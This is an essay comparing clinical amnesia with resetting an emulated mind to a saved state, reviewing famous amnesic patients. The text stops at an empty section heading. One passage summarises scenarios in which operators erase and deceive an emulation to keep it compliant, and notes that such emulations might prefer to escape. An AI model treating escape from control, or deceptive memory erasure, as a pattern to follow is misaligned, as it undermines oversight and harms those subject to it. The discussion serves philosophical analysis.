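# Amnesia as a Model for Resetting an Emulated Mind: Where It Fails and What Carries Over

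## What is a rollback, and why compare it with amnesia?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would reproduce a person's brain in a computer closely enough for the model to think and behave as that person would. The model is called an emulation. Because an emulation would be software, whoever controls the computer (its operator) could pause it or save a copy of it. In a rollback, the operator would stop the emulation and restart it from a saved copy. The emulation would then be as it was when the operator saved the copy, with no memory of anything since.

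No person has ever been through a rollback. Amnesia is the closest human experience, and doctors and psychologists have studied it for a long time, so it is the obvious evidence on how an emulation would react to learning that a stretch of its life was gone. Philosophers already make the comparison. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel wonders whether a restored AI neighbour's lost months are "more like amnesia". But most people with amnesia have brain damage, which has many effects besides memory loss, so a patient's calm or distress may be due more to the damage than to the missing memories.

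### Full and partial restores

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use a distinction between simulation and emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches the outputs of the thing it models by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their illustration is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it had none. The comparison with amnesia applies only to the emulation, because only the emulation has the diarist's memories to lose.

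Even if the engineering succeeds, an emulation might not be conscious, and even a conscious one might not be the same person as its original, as Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics*. We can ask how an emulation would react without settling either question, because a faithful emulation would, by definition, react as the person would. But both questions matter a great deal to whether the reaction counts morally.

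A saved state is a complete stored copy of an emulation at one moment. Besides memories, it would have to include whatever the program keeps of the brain's chemistry, its electrical activity at that instant and the simulated body. In a full restore, the operator returns all of this to the saved state, including mood and habits. In a partial restore, the operator removes some memories and leaves other changes in place. An emulation that had spent the month since the save learning the piano and quarrelling with a colleague would lose both the skill and the grudge in a full restore. After a partial restore, it might keep either one without knowing where it came from.

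A full restore is also simpler than a partial one, though it sounds more drastic. The operator copies back every value the program held at the time of saving, which restores the old memories without anyone needing to know how or where the brain model stores them. For a partial restore, the operator has to find the memories first, and the science for that is thin. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains in the hope of later revival. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in this line of work are probably more optimistic than scientists at large. Even if the 17 are right, an operator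 who wanted to remove the memories of a single day would still need to know which connections to change.

### Where human emulation stands

No human emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues accept a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and no research group has yet recorded that share of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest recordings are from larval zebrafish (about 80% of the brain) and the worm *C. elegans* (about half its neurons). The largest piece of human tissue mapped in enough detail to show synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. That is less than 0.0001% of the brain, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Engineers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computing clusters, but these were feasibility tests with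 much simplified neurons.

Emulation of the fruit fly is further along. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues covers more than 127,400 fly neurons and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, agreed with 91% of 164 experimental predictions (Shiu is one of the survey's five authors). In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and showed a virtual insect that walks, cleans its head and feeds. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines how much of this kind of work rests on measurement. In Shiu's model, the wiring map supplies which neurons connect and by how many contacts. Another model predicts whether a contact excites or inhibits, and every neuron gets the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. A wiring map also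 doesn't show how a contact changes when the animal learns.

Learning is the gap that matters most for rollback. A model whose connections never change forms no lasting memories, so restoring it to an earlier state would erase nothing of the kind that amnesic patients lose. Zanichelli and colleagues do not count a model as even a minimal emulation unless it has "full dynamic plasticity", with connections that grow and disappear. They also grade models by whether they can keep learning for seconds, days or years. An emulation would need to be towards the long end of that scale before a rollback could erase a month of its memories.

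Work on human brains is much less detailed. Inc. Russia reports that an international team has built models of 6,986 individual people's brains from their MRI scans, but each model consists of 90 connected regions and no individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2 November 2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the data. That model would combine data from all of them, whereas an emulation reproduces one person. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a recent review that measurement is a bigger obstacle than computing power, because electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue and so cannot follow a living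 brain as it changes.

Estimates of when brain emulation will arrive depend on the animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, reports that emulations of creatures with under a million neurons may arrive within the decade, and that a human brain has about a million times more neurons than a fly's. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, describes the human case as "likely a few decades away". Until then, any claim about how a rolled-back human emulation would react is an inference from people whose situation was different.

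### Who wants to roll emulations back?

Writers on emulation have nonetheless treated rollback as something operators would often want to do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that people work far better when they are rested and undistracted than they do on average. An operator could save an emulation's state regularly, find the moment at which it worked best, and start a copy from that moment whenever a short task came in. The operator would delete the copy when it finished and start a fresh one for the next task. If the work needed background knowledge, the operator would save a new state after the emulation had learned the material. Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply output severalfold for tasks of under an hour or so.

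Operators might also roll back emulations to keep them loyal. Copies of one emulation would start with the same values but drift apart as their experiences differed, so Shulman imagines each copy working for a short period before being replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. He also imagines treaty inspectors whose governments regularly revert them to saved states, so that the inspectors could investigate a rival country without bringing its secrets home.

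These emulations do not mind because Shulman is describing what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. He expects that emulations with ordinary self-concern "would prefer to escape". To show that acceptance is at least possible, he uses a comparison with something very like amnesia, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. People who think that psychological similarity is what matters in survival might see deletion and replacement by last night's copy as no worse than waking up after a night of carousing with no memory of it. The comparison is generous, because the drinker chose to drink, lost only a few hours, and has no reason to suspect that anybody wanted the evening forgotten. None of this would be true of an emulation that lost a month to somebody else's decision.

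In a thought experiment in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a company of the 2080s called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, and tests her until she reliably acts in human interests. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It also erases her memory regularly when she behaves well, to keep her from forming subversive plans. It frequently returns her to "earlier, more productive states", partly because her psychology ages although her hardware does not, and her performance drops sharply after more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. For many office tasks, the company finds that Emma does best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

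Bradley and Saad cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) for the routine erasures, and both Bostrom and Shulman for the returns to productive states. An erasure followed by adjusted parameters resembles a partial restore, because Emma keeps the changes the company made to her, while a return to an earlier state is a full restore if nothing from the later period survives.

Emma fits the strict definition of an emulation poorly, because OpenMind builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers and she does not reproduce any one person. Bradley and Saad also say they are not predicting how a typical emulation will fare. Still, their scenario shows that a company could have commercial and safety reasons to erase an emulation's memory repeatedly, even without malice. Neither work dwells on the moment when an emulation learns of the erasure. Shulman's emulations accept their deletion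 in advance, and OpenMind relies heavily on deceiving Emma.

### Thirty days in March

Suppose an operator saves an emulation's state on 1 March and then lets it run for 30 days. On 31 March the operator carries out a full restore and tells the restored emulation that it ran through March and that the operator erased that month on purpose. The time between the two dates is the erased period. The restored emulation remembers nothing after 1 March. The restore changes only the emulation. People who dealt with it in March still remember doing so, its messages are still in their inboxes, and some of its work is probably half finished.

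Kent assumes that an emulation running in a sealed environment is deterministic, so the same starting state, surroundings and string of random numbers would produce the same life again. An emulation restarted on 31 March from its 1 March state therefore begins exactly as it was on 1 March, and would live through the same month if it met the same inputs. Any difference in its behaviour has to come from what reaches it after the restart, such as the date on a calendar, the operator's message or somebody's odd manner towards it. Amnesia doesn't allow such a clean separation, because whatever took the patient's memory usually also changed the brain that now has to take in the news of the loss.

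Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, three of which matter here. Episodic memory is memory of events one has lived through, such as an argument on 12 March. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, such as the name of a colleague who joined that month, without the memory of learning them. Implicit memory is learning that affects behaviour or feeling without conscious recall, such as getting faster at a task with practice or flinching at the voice of the person one argued with. A full restore removes all three for the erased period, whereas a patient with amnesia can forget the argument and still flinch at the voice.

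Amnesia has two forms, which often occur together. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before an injury, illness or attack. Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories. It can be brief, as in transient global amnesia, a sudden attack that passes within hours. The restored emulation would have something like retrograde amnesia covering exactly 30 days. It would have no anterograde amnesia, because a brain model that could form memories on 1 March can still form them on 31 March. If someone told it about the rollback, it would remember being told.

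### When does a clinical finding carry over?

A clinical finding carries over to emulations only if what produced it in patients would also be present after a rollback. Take a cyclist who falls, loses all memory of the hour before the fall, and has a headache for a week. The headache and the memory gap arrive together, and a careless reader of many such case notes might conclude that losing an hour of memory hurts. But the blow to the head caused the headache. A rollback involves no blow, so the headache does not carry over. (An emulation with a simulated headache on 1 March would have it again on 31 March, but that headache would come from the saved state and would have nothing to do with forgetting.)

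Most findings are harder to judge than headaches because they have more than one possible cause. A patient who weeps on hearing that they have lost a month of memory may be upset by the news, or an injury may have left them prone to weeping. We can't apply the rule to such a case until somebody finds patients who have only one of the two causes, such as people with a memory gap but no lasting damage.

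The rule also applies to things that patients do not do. If few of them are angry with anyone about their lost memories, that may be because nobody took the memories away. We could not then use their lack of anger to predict how an emulation would react if its operator deliberately erased its memories of March and said so.

Six differences between amnesia and a rollback decide most of the cases. The table's entries for the emulation are inferences from the definition of a full restore, since there is nothing yet to observe.

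| Difference | Most patients with amnesia | Emulation after the full restore of 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Injury or illness has harmed the brain | Brain model exactly as it was on 1 March |
| Confusion | Common, especially early on | No more than on 1 March, apart from the wrong date |
| Traces | Feelings and habits from the forgotten time can survive | None inside the emulation; records and other people's memories remain |
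| Competence | Often poor at learning and at keeping hold of an explanation | Can understand the news, remember it and look into it |
| Known cause | Illness or accident | A decision by an operator whom the emulation can name |
| Whose past was lost | The patient's own, on the ordinary view | Disputed: its own, or that of a run that ended on 31 March |

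## How much of amnesic patients' calm or distress comes from brain damage?

The best-known amnesic patients reacted very differently to their condition. Henry Molaison stayed calm for more than fifty years, while Clive Wearing wrote repeatedly in his diary that he had just woken from something like death. Both men had serious brain damage as well as missing memories, so their cases are relevant to emulations only if the missing memories caused their reactions.

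### Henry Molaison

Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. during his lifetime, had minor epileptic seizures from the age of 10 and major ones from 15. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes because even very high doses of medication had failed. This region contains the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events, and the amygdala, which is important for fear and other emotions. H.M. had fewer seizures after the surgery, but he no longer recognised the hospital staff who cared for him daily. He could hold a good conversation but not remember it several minutes later. His attention and language were normal and his IQ was above average, so he became the standard example of amnesia in an otherwise working mind.

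H.M.'s calm therefore looks like evidence that people can lose their memories without minding much. Suzanne Corkin, the neuroscientist who studied him for decades, thought the amnesia itself explained his calm. BrainFacts' *Patient Zero*, a review of her book about him, quotes her argument that much of the anxiety of daily life comes from dwelling on memories and planning for the future. He could do little of either, which is "why Henry lived much of his life with little stress".

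But the operation also removed brain tissue involved in emotion. In *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) reconstructed H.M.'s brain from photographed slices and confirmed that Scoville had removed most of the amygdala on both sides. He had also removed the front part of the hippocampus, which on current models has more to do with emotion and stress than with remembering events. Annese and colleagues suggest that this loss may explain H.M.'s dampened emotions, poor motivation and lack of initiative. They add that it is hard to separate the effect of removing the amygdala from the effect of cutting its connections to the rest of the brain.

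Amnesia and the missing amygdala are both possible causes of H.M.'s placidity. Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, tried to separate them for one part of it. Clinicians had noticed that H.M. rarely mentioned pain, hunger or thirst. The researchers tested how he perceived painful heat, compared this with his other bodily senses, and asked him how hungry and thirsty he was before and after meals. They then compared his results with those of five other people with global amnesia, who should have had the same trouble if memory loss made people fail to notice or report hunger. They concluded that H.M.'s memory deficit did not account for his poor grasp of his internal states, which they attributed to the removal of his amygdala.

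*Hunger, Satiety, and Their Vulnerabilities*, a review of appetite research, reports that H.M. rated his hunger over six days on a 100-point scale from very hungry to very full. His ratings stayed around 50 whether or not he had just eaten. All eight comparison subjects, some with brain injuries and some without, felt fuller after a meal. H.M. would also eat a second main meal almost immediately after finishing the first.

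Later work has made the amygdala's role less certain. *Hippocampal-dependent appetitive control is impaired by experimental exposure to a Western-style diet* cites experiments in which animals became worse at telling hunger from fullness after researchers damaged only the hippocampus, leaving the amygdala intact. A man known as Roger lost most of his limbic system (a group of structures involved in emotion and memory) to a viral brain infection at 28. He has dense amnesia and no working amygdala on either side, but he kept his emotional awareness of pain, according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. So neither amnesia nor the loss of the amygdala is enough to explain why H.M. said so little about his pain.

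This dispute matters for neurology but makes little difference to emulations, because both sides attribute the patients' emotional state to missing brain tissue. A restored emulation would have its amygdala and hippocampus intact, or at least as they were in the saved state.

Corkin attributes H.M.'s calm to his amnesia, but that explanation doesn't carry over to a reset emulation either. H.M. could not recollect a single specific event from his life before the operation, and he formed almost no new memories afterwards. An emulation that lost March would still remember everything up to 1 March, including its regrets, and could still worry about April. Losing one month would not give it whatever peace H.M. got from having almost no past to dwell on.

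Annese and colleagues also found an unexpected small area of damage in the left frontal lobe, just above the eye socket. It was the only damage to the gross structure of the cortex outside the region where Scoville had operated. Scoville had lifted the frontal lobes with metal retractors, so he could plausibly have caused it. But the examination did not establish whether the cause was a tear or a blood vessel, and MRI scans in 1992 and 1993 had shown a frontal cortex that looked generally normal. Corkin, in an interview carried by Medical Xpress (2014), said it was unclear whether the lesion had affected H.M.'s behaviour, so it would be wrong to attribute his calm to it. The lesion is better evidence of how hard it is to be sure that a patient has lost only memory, because it was unexpected even in H.M., who may have been the most studied patient in neuroscience.

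### Clive Wearing

Wearing was an eminent English musician in his mid-forties when he developed herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, in March 1985. Sacks (2007), in *The Abyss*, calls his amnesia the most devastating ever recorded, with a memory span of only seconds. Rathbone (2009) reports that on a standard interview about his own life, Wearing scored abnormally for every period he had lived through, both for events and for facts about himself. He was unaware of any days before the present one.

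Herpes encephalitis usually damages more than the hippocampus. *Postencephalitic amnesia with long term-working memory impairment* (Baldivia, Saa and colleagues, 2008) describes how the virus kills tissue in the inner temporal lobes and in the basal forebrain, an area further forward at the base of the brain. The mental effects depend on how far the damage spreads. It left Wearing with almost no access to his past and unable to form new memories.

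For years one amnesic patient insisted that he had only just woken up. He repeatedly wrote "I am now awake" in his diary, and in one entry he called his illness "like death till now". Whether this is strong evidence that losing one's memories is horrifying depends on why he kept saying he had just woken up. Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008), in *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, consider three explanations: delusion, impaired consciousness and coping strategy.

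If Wearing was deluded, he held a false belief that evidence could not shift, as some psychiatric patients do. If his consciousness was impaired, he was describing his experience fairly accurately, because each moment felt to him like the first. If he was coping, "I have just woken up" was the most sensible explanation he could find. When people can't remember the last few hours, it is usually because they were asleep, so someone who can't remember the last few minutes might assume the same.

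In August 2026, Servais, Gérard and colleagues published new evidence on these explanations in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, which describes three people in Toulouse who said similar things. All three had severe amnesia and autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. None of them had been asleep, but one said he felt as if he had woken from "a three-minute nap", and another said she felt that she was "re-existing today".

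Two of the three patients found the experience peculiar, while the third, like Wearing, did not seem to question it. Someone who remarks on how odd it feels to have just woken up is not deluded in the usual sense, so delusion can't explain all three cases. Servais and colleagues favour an explanation closer to impaired consciousness. They suggest that the brain normally links each moment to the one before, and that a patient who cannot retain the previous moment may experience the present one as a fresh beginning. The patients were awake, talkative and able to describe what was in front of them, so on this account they were still conscious but had lost the continuity of consciousness.

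H.M. used very similar words. He often volunteered that his state was "like waking from a dream", and the psychologists who recorded the phrase in 1968 took it for a stereotyped description. That is closer to the coping explanation. The words may have been a habit of speech for H.M. but described a vivid experience for the other patient.

Servais and colleagues think hippocampal damage alone is unlikely to produce the feeling of having just woken. People with transient global amnesia keep asking where they are, but Servais and colleagues know of none who say they have just woken. People with Alzheimer's disease, which commonly shrinks the hippocampus, don't usually describe the feeling either. Servais and colleagues suspect a wider network that includes the thalamus, and they think sudden damage may matter more than slow decline. They also allow that doctors may have missed the feeling in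 other patients, and they offer their three cases only as a source of hypotheses.

Roger also contrasts with Wearing here. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes what appears to be the same man as "patient R", who has profound amnesia after herpes encephalitis, the infection that Wearing had. R's self-awareness survived damage to the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides that reached well into the frontal lobes. Both men had the same infection and have dense amnesia, but only Wearing keeps discovering that he is conscious.

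The Toulouse cases also give rare evidence of the order in which symptoms appeared. The first patient's sister noticed in June 2019 that he had become more emotional. He began to get lost in July, and his prominent memory loss began abruptly in August. If a neurologist had first seen him in September, it might have seemed that losing his memory had upset him, although the emotional change came first. The second patient had cancer that had spread to his bones and had received radiotherapy to his whole brain. The third had epilepsy and an anxiety-depressive syndrome that her doctors attributed to the encephalitis. All three would have had reason to be distressed even if their memories had been intact.

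The impaired-consciousness explanation is the easiest to rule out for emulations, because it requires a continuing failure to remember the last few moments, which a restored emulation would not have. An emulation would have a delusion only if it already had some disorder when the operator saved it. The coping explanation could still apply, because healthy people also make up stories to cover what they can't explain. An emulation that found itself at 31 March with no memory of the month might well guess that it had been asleep or switched off. But it could check the guess and remember the answer, so it would not need to make the same guess every few minutes for years.

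### K.C.

Kent Cochrane, known as K.C., had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that left him unable to recollect any event from his life. Rosenbaum and Moscovitch report that as a young man he was carefree and boisterous, and that his family and friends called him the ringleader in mischief. *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012) describes him at 60 as polite, friendly, tranquil and reserved, and as rarely starting a conversation. K.C. agreed with the people around him that he used to be a thrill-seeker.

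K.C. did not become calm by forgetting what sort of person he had been. He still knew many facts about himself. Rathbone cites a study in which he rated his own personality and his ratings agreed with his mother's, although he could not recall a single incident to support them. This weakens the argument that he became calm because he could remember no past thrills and so had no reason to seek another.

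His brain damage was also widespread. Davidson and colleagues list a near-complete loss of the hippocampus, the septal area (a small region near the front of the brain's midline) and the rear part of the thalamus on both sides. The amygdala was damaged too, more on the left than on the right, as were several other structures connected to memory. Any of these injuries might have subdued him. He had also survived a terrible crash, depended on his family and grown thirty years older, all of which calm people down even without amnesia.

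Other patients show that brain damage can permanently change a person's mood. *Positive Emotions from Brain Injury* describes a 63-year-old man whom police had shot in the head more than two decades earlier, damaging his frontal and temporal lobes. Before the injury he had often been depressed and suicidal. Afterwards he was persistently cheerful, told childish jokes, did not take his situation seriously and never needed treatment for depression again. He is an extreme case with a history of hearing voices, but coming to terms with being shot is not a plausible explanation for his happiness.

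We can't predict a patient's temperament from the list of damaged structures either. Davidson and colleagues also studied D.A., who contracted herpes encephalitis in 1993. He lost tissue in the hippocampus, amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex (the underside of the frontal lobes) on both sides of the brain. His amnesia forced him to give up his profession, but he stayed warm and gregarious, with a keen sense of humour that he used to make up for his memory lapses. D.A. and K.C. both had severe amnesia and injury to the amygdala, but only K.C.'s character changed. This is a reason to doubt that amnesia alone made K.C. reserved.

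### Patients who do not notice the gap

Some patients are calm about their memory loss because they are unaware of it. This is common in Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that typically follows a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often in people who drink heavily. It mainly damages the thalamus and connected structures. Patients forget new events, lose track of time and place, and often confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. A patient who has spent a month on the ward may say pleasantly that he was at work yesterday. Because he believes this, he sees nothing to be upset about.

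Neurologists have long linked confabulation to the frontal lobes. On the usual account, these regions help check whether something that comes to mind is a real memory and whether it belongs to the present situation. If the check fails, the patient accepts whatever comes to mind. Baldivia and colleagues' patient, a 42-year-old man with severe amnesia after herpes encephalitis, fits this account. The disease had damaged his orbitofrontal cortex as well as his temporal lobes, and he confabulated and kept repeating the same responses.

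The link with frontal damage is only a tendency. In 1900, the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bechterew described a patient with severe memory loss, false memories and apathy, which he compared to Korsakoff's syndrome. According to *Cerebral localization of higher functions*, a history of the subject, the autopsy showed softened tissue on the inner side of both temporal lobes. A small frontal lesion could have gone unnoticed in 1900, but we have no evidence of one. Conversely, D.A. had damage to his orbitofrontal cortex on both sides but performed normally on tests of planning and control.

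Confabulation removes one of the two things we want to study, which is how somebody reacts to learning that part of their life is gone. A patient who has filled the gap with an invented week at work doesn't know about the gap, so his calm doesn't show how he would react to it. An emulation with undamaged frontal lobes that had lost its memories of March would notice the gap and probably say so. The calm of Bechterew's apathetic patient is also uninformative, because the lack of concern may have been another symptom of the damage.

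### Amnesia without a visible lesion

If brain damage is the problem, the obvious step is to look for amnesic patients without it. Patients with dissociative amnesia, also called functional or psychogenic amnesia, seem to fit because they lose access to memories of their own lives although brain scans show no injury. Pause, Zlomuzica and colleagues (2013) note in *Perspectives on Episodic-Like and Episodic Memory* that these patients can generally still form new memories, unlike H.M. or K.C. A person who has lost several years but can understand that fact, remember it and talk about it the next day is much closer to a restored emulation than Wearing was.

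*Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* re-analyses data Kikuchi and colleagues collected from two such men. The first was a 27-year-old who had been working in business for about four years. He woke up not knowing who or where he was, and worked out his name and profession from an identity card in his wallet. Most of his memories came back after about two days, but he still could not remember roughly the last four and a half years. His attention, language, reasoning and ability to learn were normal, and so were his scans. The second man was 52 and lost his memory after hitting a guardrail on the way to work. He had a few bruises, and his head scan was normal.

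However, before his memory loss, the younger man had been very busy at work and worried about his approaching marriage. He forgot roughly his whole working life. Pause and colleagues define dissociative amnesia as a failure to retrieve memories after traumatic events and stress that the person found intolerable, and they report the common assumption that it protects people from memories they could not bear. If this is right, a patient with dissociative amnesia is calmer because he no longer has to remember something dreadful. An emulation rolled back after an uneventful month would get no such relief.

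Distress in these patients is just as hard to interpret, because they were under strain before they forgot anything. Markowitsch (2013) points out in *Memory and Self* that a person in a depressed state is more likely to take in new information in a negative way. An exhausted, frightened man who is told he has lost four years of memories may therefore take it worse than a healthy man would. To separate the effect of the strain, we'd need to know how he would have taken other bad news that week.

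A brain that looks normal on a scan may still work abnormally. Pause and colleagues list several studies in which dissociative amnesia was accompanied by altered activity in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes. The altered activity may cause the memory loss or result from the stress. Either way, the patient's brain works differently than it did before, which a full restore would rule out.

P.P., a patient with functional amnesia, complained of severe emotional flattening, which clinicians have often reported alongside this kind of memory loss. In *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia*, Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues (2008) showed P.P. and 13 control subjects film extracts, some peaceful and some frightening, and asked them to name the emotion in each. They also recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal because people sweat slightly,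 and activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together in a frown. P.P. and the controls all recognised the emotions perfectly, but skin conductance and frowning increased during the frightening films in the controls and not in P.P.

The experiment measured P.P.'s responses while the films were playing, not whether a feeling outlasts the memory of what caused it, which other researchers have used films to study. Tramoni and colleagues conclude that functional amnesia is more than a memory disorder, and that P.P.'s weak bodily responses may explain the flattening.

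Several explanations fit a single case like P.P.'s. Whatever blocked P.P.'s memories may also have blocked the bodily side of emotion. P.P. may have responded weakly to films before the amnesia began, which a comparison with 13 other people cannot reveal. Or other people's fear may affect someone less once they are cut off from their own past. Only the last explanation would give us a reason to expect flattened emotion in an emulation that had lost a month, and even then the comparison is limited, because P.P.'s retrograde amnesia was severe, while the emulation would keep every year before the save. Tramoni and colleagues also limit the label "functional amnesia" to people with no known brain injury or psychiatric history. Someone who fits that definition could still have an undetected condition, and H.M.'s frontal lesion went undetected for a long time.

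### Do the same patterns appear when only the hippocampus is damaged?

The argument so far has been that patients' other injuries confound the comparison. A defender of the comparison can answer that neurologists have also studied people whose damage is largely confined to the hippocampus, and that these people resemble each other. If patients with a healthy amygdala and healthy frontal lobes still share a pattern of calm or distress, the amnesia must be producing it, and we can ask whether an emulation would share it. This seems to me the best reply, because the defender accepts the confounds and tries to work around them.

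Patients with damage limited to the hippocampus lose their memory for events but typically keep their intelligence, language and manners. Their memory loss is milder than that of H.M., who had also lost neighbouring tissue, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. Servais and colleagues cite research in which the minds of people with hippocampal damage wandered mostly to the present, while those of healthy people drifted towards the past or the future. Researchers disagree about how well such patients can imagine events that have not happened. Some patients have trouble judging hunger and fullness, as H.M. did.

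Their social lives also tend to shrink. Davidson and colleagues gave a questionnaire about friends, family and activities to the relatives of K.C. and D.A., and to H.C. herself, a 23-year-old woman whose hippocampi were abnormally small, probably because she was starved of oxygen at a week old. All three scored 7 on a scale of social activity where 7 means "never". The average was 3.4 for the men's controls and 4.5 for hers. K.C. had made no new close friends in three decades, and D.A. had made one in two decades. Both numbers were below average, but the differences weren't statistically significant with such small samples. H.C. had a normal number of close relationships and was engaged.

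H.C. is also the patient who best supports the idea that amnesia and cheerfulness go together. She is bubbly and even-tempered. She knows she has a memory problem and treats it with humour and acceptance. She doesn't confabulate to cover for it, at least as Davidson and colleagues describe her, and nobody has reported damage to her amygdala.

But these patients all have a continuing inability to form new memories of events. Their thoughts stay near the present because they can't remember yesterday, and they find it hard to build new friendships with people whose last visit they have forgotten. Amnesia causes this pattern, but a restored emulation would not have this kind of amnesia, because it could still form new memories.

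The link between the front of the hippocampus and emotion suggests that the hippocampus does more than store events, so damage confined to it isn't purely a loss of memory. The damage also usually extends beyond it. When researchers examined H.C. as part of a group of people with the same condition, the group had reduced tissue in the thalamus, the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help control movement and habit) and part of the cortex as well. Moreover, H.C. has never had a normal memory for events. She has accepted a condition she grew up with, and has never had to hear that a month she once remembered is gone.

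The reply shows that a person with amnesia can be even-tempered without amygdala damage, so injury to the emotional parts of the brain can't be the only reason for calm in every amnesic patient. It doesn't show that a person with an intact brain would stay calm on hearing that they had lost a month.

If H.M.'s calm came from his injuries, that shows only that such damage can make somebody calm. We don't know what he would have felt without it, so we can't conclude that an emulation without those injuries would be distraught. H.M. is a poor case for operators to cite in defense of routine rollbacks, because he could barely tell whether he had eaten. Critics who cite Wearing also have a poor comparison, since he discovered his loss afresh every few minutes and a restored emulation would discover it once.

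## Would the restored emulation be confused?

H.M. and Clive Wearing never recovered, so nobody could see how either man would have reacted to his loss with a working memory. Transient global amnesia allows that comparison within one person. For some hours the patient cannot form new memories, much like H.M. Then the ability returns, but memories of the attack do not, leaving a small permanent gap in an otherwise sound memory. The emulation restored on 31 March is in roughly the same position, except that its gap is a month long.

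### What happens in an attack

In late November 1957, a 55-year-old schoolteacher from Brooklyn went with his wife to meet their daughter in a department store. He excused himself, and about 35 minutes later he was bewildered, asking where he was and where he was going. His daughter, a physician, noticed that he kept repeating the same questions and had lost his memory of recent events. A neurological examination was normal, as was an EEG about five hours after the attack began. His memory started to return that evening and was normal the next day, apart from a gap covering the hours when he was confused. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* retells the case, which the neurologist Morris Bender presented to colleagues in New York in 1958.

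Modern descriptions are very similar. *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that begin suddenly in patients who stay awake, know who they are and can hold a conversation. They can keep new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, look perplexed and troubled, and repeatedly ask about the time and how they got there. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, reports that their language, arithmetic and reasoning are intact. Marin-Garcia, in *Neurocognitive Perspective of Transient Global Amnesia*, cites patients who drove a car, cooked, played the organ or conducted a concert during an attack.

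Patients repeat their questions because they forget the answers. A patient who asks "How did I get here?" and hears that his wife drove him understands the reply. Patients can usually repeat back a string of digits as well as healthy people can, so they can take in a short answer. But within three minutes the patient has forgotten it and has the same reason to ask again. Marin-Garcia notes that patients use the same words each time and even make the same comments on the answers. Each question is sensible, and only someone who remembers the earlier ones can tell that it is a repeat.

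Patients are more often confused about the date than about where they are. Marin-Garcia describes a study in which 17 patients did about as well as healthy people on questions about where they were, but badly on questions about the date. She suggests that they work out the place from their surroundings and general knowledge. A hospital ward is easy to recognise, but it doesn't show what day it is. Unlike people who confabulate, patients don't fill the gap with false memories.

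Patients in the middle of an amnesia attack also knew they were ill but did not recognize the problem as amnesia, and they overrated their own memory. Hainselin, Quinette and colleagues (2012) reported this in *Awareness of disease state without explicit knowledge of memory failure*, after questioning 20 patients during an attack, others as they recovered, and 14 healthy people. Patients can miss their own amnesia because noticing that your memory is failing requires remembering that you have forgotten things.

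El Otmani, Barbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Memory and Resting‐State Connectivity in Acute Transient Global Amnesia*, showed 20 patients pictures of animals in scenes, tested them a minute later, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The patients did poorly but were right more often when they felt sure. The researchers suggest that patients can tell whether a particular memory is there, but may not realise that they have stopped forming new ones.

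Memory then returns gradually, and memories of the most recent period come back last. El Otmani and colleagues tested the same patients on the day of the attack, on the third day and after three months. In one test the patients did small tasks, such as rolling a die and smelling two odours, and had to recall them four minutes later. On the third day they still did worse on this test than healthy people, although they recognised pictures equally well. After three months they matched healthy people on both tests. Brain scans showed tiny lesions in the hippocampus in 10 of the 20 patients on the day of the attack, 18 on the third day and none at three months.

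The morning after an attack is therefore too early for a fair comparison with an emulation. Some weeks or months later, most patients have a combination not found in the previous section, a brain that looks and performs much as it did before but has no memory of some hours.

### How long attacks last, and how common they are

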